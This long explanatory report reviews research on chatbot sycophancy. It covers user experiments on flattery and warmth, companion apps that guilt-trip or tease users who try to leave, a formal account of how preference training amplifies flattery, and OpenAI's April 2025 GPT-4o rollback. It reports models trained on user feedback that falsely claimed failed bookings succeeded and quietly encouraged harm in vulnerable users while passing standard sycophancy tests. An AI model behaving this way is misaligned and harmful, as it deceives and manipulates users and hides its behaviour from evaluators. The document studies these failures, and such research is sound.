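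Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the default averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the accuracy-first version. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on satisfaction, trust or respect. With only about 50 people using each version, the experiment could have missed differences of about a fifth of a point, but it would probably have detected a gain as large as the default's over the accuracy-first version.

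The discussions were about matters of opinion, so the ratings do not show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have rated the accuracy-first version lower because of the way it disagreed. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with a chatbot's feedback. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, and those with the mildly sycophantic version about 7, but the quality of the finished emails did not differ measurably. In the discussions, participants averaged a little over three exchanges whichever version they had, so the more satisfying versions did not hold their attention for longer.

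### Obvious flattery

Chatbots with exaggerated flattery may fail to gain approval because users start to notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people in three samples to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning it; obsequiousness, meaning excessive flattery and eagerness to please; and excitement about the conversation.

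In the two later samples, which totalled 586 people, the researchers correlated these ratings with how much readers trusted the chatbot and whether they would want to use it themselves. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. Higher ratings for obsequiousness went with less trust (−0.26 and −0.34 in the two samples) and less intention to use the chatbot (−0.18 and −0.23). Higher ratings for excitement went with more of both (0.24 to 0.32). Ratings for uncritical agreement had practically no link to either. Overall sycophancy ratings were also unrelated to intention to use the chatbot, because the attractive and unattractive parts cancelled out.

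These correlations cannot show that flattery caused the distrust, since a reader who disliked a chatbot for other reasons might also have called it a flatterer. But they suggest that telling a chatbot to be more sycophantic can add both something people like and something they dislike. This is consistent with a study by Sun and Wang, which, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, found that agreement without flattery increased trust in AI.

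The readers in these samples were also judging flattery aimed at someone else. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who discussed their own conduct in the live chats, often took agreement for fairness. Someone reading the bread seller's conversation may see fawning where the bread seller saw good judgement. If so, flattery can please the user and still look bad to the reporters, judges and business customers who read the transcript later.

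### Liking and wanting a companion

A chatbot can also win users over by acting as a friend. Kirk and colleagues measured how the appeal of this relationship-seeking behaviour depends on its strength. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a change to those numbers that made an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, more relationship-seeking, and applied it in different amounts. The amount, λ, ran from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest, with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

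The researchers ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. In both trials, the researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy.

After each conversation, participants in the four-week trial rated their chatbot from 0 to 100. Averaged over the month, they rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. They liked moderate warmth best, at a λ of about 0.5. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.3. The warmest version scored lower, although a separate check with 297 people had found that its replies were still coherent. The researchers compare this drop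 to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human.

The appeal of warmth also faded. After the first conversation, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for being engaging, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per conversation while the cold ones gained 0.19. At those rates the gap would have closed after roughly 12 more conversations, but the trial ended too early to show whether it would.

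People stayed attached even as their enjoyment faded. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but someone can keep checking a social media feed after it stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress, or how sad participants felt when conversations ended. This distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily access. People who had used the warm versions were also keener to seek AI companionship in future.

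Liking and wanting the chatbot rose together for 45% of participants. Another 23% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. There was about one extra case for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. Four weeks with a warm chatbot brought no measurable improvement in emotional or social health.

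Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires. To test behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, though participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Goodbyes were most common at a moderate level of warmth but fairly common with the coldest version, so the warm and cold versions did not differ on average.

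The result seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, where the feeling of being understood grew over three weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial it declined, and it declined faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. But Ibrahim and colleagues changed whether the chatbot affirmed the user's views while keeping its tone the same, whereas Kirk and colleagues changed how much it behaved like a friend. Agreement may keep its appeal longer than a friendly persona, because the chatbot can tell users they are right about each new problem they bring. No experiment has yet compared the two directly.

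When companies select chatbot behavior based on single conversations, it matters whether they measure how much users like a chatbot or how much they want to return to it. Ratings from first conversations would overstate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later. A company that relies on return rates could keep favoring that chatbot after users have stopped enjoying it.

### Keeping users who try to leave

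Companion apps are a clear case of engagement without enjoyment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, they had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. Flourish, a wellbeing app, never tried to hold the user back. The other five tried to in 37.4% of their replies, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or claimed that the companion would suffer. Others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few described physically stopping the user from leaving.

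The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. On average, people who received a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. Those whose chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the polite farewell, though by less.

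Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that all five tactics produced, but enjoyment did not explain why users stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but made no difference to enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 of the first experiment's conversations in which the user had replied to a manipulative message. In 75% of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the user was being polite. A company that judged its chatbot by conversation length would have counted all of these conversations as successes.

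In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a goodbye exchange with a fictional companion app and asked how they would react. When the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm and refused to let them go, the average intention to stop using the app was 74 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. The intention to speak badly of the app was 67, compared with 35. The hint about one more thing, which had kept people the longest, raised neither. These were reactions to a single imagined exchange, and users might tire of the hint if it were repeated. Still, a tactic that holds users' attention without annoying them benefits the company within that chat, with no obvious harm to its reputation.

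### A preference with a peak

The experiments on agreement and flattery conflict less than they first appear to, because they compared different pairs of chatbots:

| Experiment | Less flattering version | More flattering version | Which did users prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Disapproves of the user's conduct | Affirms about as often as commercial models | More flattering |
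| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | Neutral or challenging | Actively affirms | More flattering, for 54.6% of users |
| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Default | More flattering |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | Told to build the user's confidence | Less flattering, very slightly |

Flattery wins when the alternative is neutral or critical, and stops winning when the alternative is an ordinary chatbot. This is what one would expect if approval rises with the amount of flattery, reaches a peak and then falls. Suppose flattery *s* runs from 0 to 1, and users' average rating out of 100 is

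rating = 70 − 40(*s* − 0.5)²

A blunt chatbot with *s* = 0 scores 60, a default one with *s* = 0.4 scores 69.6, and an exaggerated one with *s* = 0.7 scores 68.4. Two researchers could therefore measure the same preference correctly and reach opposite conclusions. One who compared the blunt chatbot with the default would find a gain of 9.6 points and conclude that users reward flattery, while one who compared the default with the exaggerated version would find a loss of 1.2 points and conclude that they don't.

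The numbers in this formula are invented. The evidence for a peak is strongest for relationship-seeking behaviour, because Kirk and colleagues observed one directly by testing five doses in the same trial. For flattery and agreement, the peak is inferred from separate experiments with different models, subjects and scales. Its position probably also depends on the subject, since people may want more support in a quarrel with a friend than in working out a tax bill.

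The peak could also be higher in ordinary use than in these experiments. The exaggerated chatbots were following a short instruction to be more agreeable, which may have made them clumsy. A model trained on users' approval could learn subtler flattery that they like better. None of the experiments observed whether people chose to come back. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would return, while Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues recruited people who had agreed to a schedule of conversations. OpenAI's A/B test did involve ordinary users, who liked the sycophantic update.

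Even so, a peak changes the first half of the hypothesis. The two-company example gave every flattering variant the same bonus *b*, as if more flattery always won. If users' preference for flattery peaks at some level, the bonus shrinks as a chatbot approaches that level and turns negative beyond it. Users themselves then favor chatbots that flatter less, and a company that tones down an extreme version may only be giving them what they prefer.

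The two levels of selection conflict only if users prefer more flattery than the company can safely allow. The company would then have to make its chatbot less flattering than users like and accept lower ratings. The flattery it would need to remove is moderate, and users often mistake moderate flattery for honest advice, so few are likely to complain about it.

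## How does training turn a small user preference into a strong habit?

In the experiments on quarrels, people rated affirming replies only 9% to 15% higher than critical ones. Training can turn a preference this small into a much larger change in behaviour, because it shifts the model towards whichever kind of reply earns more reward. The shift is not proportional to the raters' preference, and its size depends partly on settings that engineers choose for other reasons.

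### From ratings to replies

Companies usually turn raters' comparisons into a reward signal by fitting a reward model, a program that scores replies. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two replies' scores gives the share of raters expected to pick the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 0.5 means 62% pick the higher-scoring reply.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to earn more reward. Without any restraint, the chatbot would end up producing only the replies that score highest, including bad ones that the reward model overrates by mistake. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β (beta) multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the replies have moved. The best balance between reward and penalty follows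 a standard formula, from which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start their analysis:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose 20% of a model's replies flatter and 62% of raters prefer flattery, which gives it 0.5 more reward. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4. The odds were 1 to 4 and become 7.4 to 4, so the share of flattering replies rises from 20% to about 65%.

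The exponential comes from the way the penalty grows. If *p* is the share of flattering replies, each small increase in *p* adds reward at a constant rate of 0.5. It also adds penalty at a rate of β times the rise so far in the logarithm of the odds. Training gains nothing more once the two rates are equal, which happens when the log odds have risen by 0.5 / β, or 2. A smaller β lets the model drift further:

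| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

Raters' preferences are the same in every row. The formula describes training that reaches the best possible balance, which real training only approximates.

Training acts as selection among replies, with exp(reward / β) as the fitness. In the example, the result is the same as ten rounds of copying in which each flattering reply leaves 22% more copies than an honest one. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in any behaviour equals its covariance with this exponential weight, divided by the average weight, which is the same form as the Price equation for a single group. Here the covariance is 1.02 and the average weight is 2.28, so flattery rises by 45 percentage points.

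Selection also requires that the starting model's replies vary, with some flattering the user and others not. If only 1% of them flattered, the same training would raise the share to just 7%. Shapira and colleagues note that training barely amplifies flattery when the starting model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes.

Strong training can increase flattery even when weak training reduces it. Suppose honest replies get a reward of 0, nine in ten flattering replies get −0.3, and the tenth, which is more skilful, gets 1. The average reward for flattery is then lower than for honesty. Weak training (β = 1) reduces flattery slightly, from 20% of replies to 19%. Strong training (β = 0.25) makes the skilful flattery so much more common that the total rises to 59%. A company that checked only the average reward would expect flattery to fall in both cases.

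### Do raters and reward models favour agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies, from comparisons Anthropic had collected to train its assistants, on 23 features such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then estimated how each feature affected which reply people chose. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

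Under the formula, even a small preference would matter. If 56% of raters preferred the agreeing reply, the reward gap would be 0.24, and training with β at 0.25 would raise the share of such replies from 20% to 40%. But raters in the same data also preferred truthful replies, which works against agreement when the user is wrong. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

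Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake than to replies that correct it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one, and produced 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

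They then divided the questions by whether the reward favoured agreement or honesty. For each question, they sampled several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more replies, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second, so optimisation also strengthens honesty where the reward favours it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour replies matching their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as happens when a company trains its model on users' clicks. They have not tested this.

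### Sycophancy without a preference for it

Most researchers in the survey described earlier named training on human preferences as the main cause of sycophancy. Two studies from 2026 complicate this view. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined OLMo-3-7B, a model whose training stages and data are public. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with objections such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after its first stage of post-training, and 32% of the time after the next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

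The training pairs did not obviously favor sycophancy. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The researchers traced the change to the models that wrote the replies. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred reply and a small one the rejected reply, and the large model was 22.5 times more likely to give way when challenged. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred lowered the rate to 0.6%.

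The developers selected the large model's replies for their quality, but the student model trained on them also acquired the large model's tendency to give in to users. This could happen without anyone preferring flattery, just as a harmful gene can spread because it is common among animals in good condition.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 versions of open models from different points in training. Models fresh from pretraining already leaned towards an answer the user suggested in the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly stuck to answers they had already given when the user objected without giving a reason. All the post-trained versions gave up their answers under these objections more often than the models they came from.

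This second habit appeared in the first stage of post-training, when models imitate example replies and have not yet been trained on preferences. Later stages weakened it in the Tülu 3 models and strengthened it in the OLMo 2 models. Ratings can therefore amplify sycophancy, but some of it comes from the text and example replies that models imitate.

### Training on users' reactions

Paid raters usually judge replies to other people's questions. Training on users' own reactions gives the model more to exploit, because the conversation can reveal what each user wants to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user.

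In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the failure. The model mostly behaved well before training. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging the harmful behaviour and the booking chatbot was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

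The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints. The model scored the same on standard sycophancy tests as it had before training. Even if a chatbot always harms 2% of its users, the average rate of harm rises by at most two percentage points.

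Companies have since used real users' reactions in training. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and Meta used a heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's experiment. Only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart. Hearts were most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week.

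The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). In an A/B test, a version that gave hearts a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than a version that gave them no weight. A weight of 0.3 produced 28% more. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone.

Scores for both helpfulness and safety fell, and the fall in helpfulness was larger at the higher weight. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model also began to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect them. These results are stronger evidence than a simulation would be that user reactions can change a commercial chatbot's manner. But an overall count of hearts doesn't show whether the model treated a small group of users worse, the danger Williams and colleagues found.

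### Competing for an audience

Training for approval can also change a model's accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. An audience of 20 characters, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose one text from each pair, and the models learned from the winners. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

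The table shows the results for that version. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the untrained one. The harm rates are the percentages of texts that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the product or spread disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
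| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in five of the six cases, despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material that was not in the product description. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of disinformation nearly tripled but stayed below 5%.

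Success and harm also did not always increase together. Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing in sales, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. In a check with real people, 520 of 925 choices (56%) favoured the trained Llama's sales pitches, so its advantage did not depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou did not measure flattery, but their results show how selecting for approval can produce falsehoods that nobody asked for, much as selecting for brevity reduced accuracy in the simulated market of arithmetic agents.

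### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot can become more sycophantic towards a particular user without further training. Many chatbots save facts about their users and add them to later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, tested the effect of doing this. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions each.

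The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered each dilemma with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile based on that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
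|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the complete history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Conversations that another AI had generated, with no personal details, still raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect did not depend on the user.

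A language model judged the replies, and its verdict matched the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of a sample. The differences between models are large enough to hold despite that error rate. Because of these differences, a company could also approve a model that seems to flatter little in tests without memory, then make it far more flattering by adding a memory feature.

### Can training penalise flattery instead?

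Engineers can offset the advantage of flattery by lowering its reward. In the first example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every flattering reply would keep the share of flattering replies at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind, applied when the user holds a false belief, is the smallest change to training that stops sycophancy from growing. They have not tested their version on a real model, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a similar penalty when choosing the best of several replies.

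Such a penalty depends on a detector that recognises flattery. Suppose the detector misses three in ten flattering replies because they flatter through omission or tone. With the penalty of 0.5, the share of flattering replies would still rise from 20% to 42%, and three-quarters of those would be the kind the detector misses. A far heavier penalty would remove almost all the detectable flattery, but the kind the detector misses would still make up 36% of all replies.

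Williams and colleagues observed this kind of shift when they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Mixing in conventional safety data worked poorly in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved scores on standard safety tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that it had solved the problem.

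Deleting the training pairs that seemed most responsible for OLMo-3's sycophancy also failed. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of them with little effect, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies worked, but few companies would want to train a model to imitate the weaker of two teachers. The researchers recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or drawing replies from a large pool of models. OLMo-3 trained only on pairs from such a pool gained less than half as much sycophancy as it did from the full dataset.

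Correcting one type of sycophancy may leave others in place, and the model's replies might not show which ones remain. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed types of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The replies looked so alike that a classifier reading only the text identified the type just 57.8% of the time, yet the model's internal activity separated the three types perfectly.

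Yao and colleagues' results show how a narrow test can mislead. Post-training made models more confident in their answers, so they followed a wrong suggestion in the original question less often. A company that tested only this way would have seen an improvement. But when the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, the post-trained models abandoned between 61% and 100% of their correct answers.

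But the models differed widely. OLMo 2 gave up even its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct kept about three-quarters of its firmest ones. Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of the training caused the difference. Both models had been post-trained, though, so post-training does not necessarily make a model abandon answers it has good reason to keep.

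## What happened when OpenAI's tests favoured a flattering model?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users mocked for its flattery, and withdrew it within five days. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account of its mistake and The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, whose accounts inform *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI changed direction several more times after the withdrawal.

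### Counting return visits

When Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022, the company's researchers cared mainly about whether their demonstrations impressed people. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalls that this was controversial and that colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

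Users' votes also shaped GPT-4o itself, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on users' choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

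Early versions trained heavily in this way did hardly any better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. One person who worked on the model called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump. Some employees warned that relying too much on these votes could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them for later updates because the model was so popular with users. OpenAI had therefore been selecting for users' approval for about a year before the update that caused the trouble.

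### The choice of HH

For the April 2025 update, engineers made many candidate versions, each with a slightly different training recipe. They A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety on some users. A candidate that staff called HH performed best. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

The A/B test compared whole models, so it cannot show how much of HH's advantage came from flattery. HH also had changes to its memory and more recent training data, and engineers had been trying to improve its science and coding. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which users did not want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already give. The A/B test does show that any dislike of the flattery was too weak to cancel out whatever else users liked about HH.

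HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Both accounts agree on the decision. OpenAI's leaders had good test results but doubts from testers, and they launched HH because users had liked it.

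OpenAI's Model Behavior team had tried to control a variant that won at the conversation level, but it had no measurement of sycophancy to set against the A/B test. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy on the grounds that it "erodes trust", as Fortune reported during the episode. None of the tests before launch measured it, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Ten days before the release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before deploying a model.

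### Why the checks on each change missed the problem

According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of those changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.4. In the training formula with β at 0.25, a model that starts with 20% flattering replies ends up as follows:

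| Changes included | Lead of the honest reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 2% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 10% |
| All three | −0.2 | 36% |

An engineer who tested each change alone would see flattery rise from 0.5% to 2% of replies, and could easily miss the increase. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

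### Five days in April

OpenAI began to release HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved "intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of its praise. The chatbot told a user who proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the chatbot praised their clarity. Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive, warned that training models to please people is dangerous.

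Many of these users had set out to provoke the chatbot, whereas the A/B test measured how a small sample of users reacted to their own conversations. So a company can get accurate results from such a test and still be surprised by the public response.

OpenAI's staff spent the weekend monitoring users' feedback and the company's own data. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The ChatGPT teams met that day and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

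Business customers do not appear to have forced the withdrawal. In explaining it, OpenAI mentioned user feedback and internal signals but no business customer, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to the company's "most vocal users". VentureBeat advised businesses to demand audits and behavioural tests in their contracts, but did not report any threatening to leave. Some may have complained in private, but a business on a contract could hardly have switched supplier in five days.

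Many businesses may not have received HH at all. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models reach them through an API, a connection between computer programs. The Decoder reported that one version of GPT-4o in the API followed every change in ChatGPT, and that OpenAI offered the GPT-4.1 models to developers who wanted something more stable. The API also offered dated versions of GPT-4o, which stay fixed when ChatGPT changes.

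There is no sign that consumers left in large numbers either. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. By the autumn it was 800 million. That growth had many causes and might have been faster without the episode, but ridicule was enough to make OpenAI act before any measurable loss of customers.

### New rules for launches

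On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It would do this based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some volunteers try certain models before release, and publish each update's known limitations. In its earlier statement, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions.

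Under this rule, Model Behavior's objection could have stopped HH. However, OpenAI gave no threshold for blocking a launch and did not say who could insist on blocking one. Managers who want to release a popular model can still decide that the testers' doubts are too slight.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with an update from late March, which staff called GG. GG was also sycophantic, and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. But it was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, so OpenAI kept it despite its flattery rather than lose these gains by going back further.

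Public embarrassment led OpenAI to withdraw the clumsy version, and hundreds of millions of people went back to GG, whose milder flattery had attracted much less ridicule. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued at the time that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it. He expected later systems to flatter more skilfully.

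Evidence about the milder version reached the company more slowly. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This made heavy use a doubtful sign of a good product, although troubled people may simply use chatbots more.

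In the spring OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal alert, over sycophancy and assigned more staff and resources to the problem. GPT-4o still remained the default for 101 days after OpenAI began withdrawing HH. During that period some users had delusions or suicidal crises while talking to GPT-4o, and several families later sued.

### GPT-5 and the protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. It described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch event.

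*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that, of the posts it examined from the following week on the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT, 27.2% complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. Of those 1,332 complaints, 406 also involved emotional engagement, such as using the chatbot for therapy or companionship, so most had no visible connection to attachment.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person said they had lost a creative partner in their business, and another said they never got to say goodbye to a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters cared about, not what most users thought.

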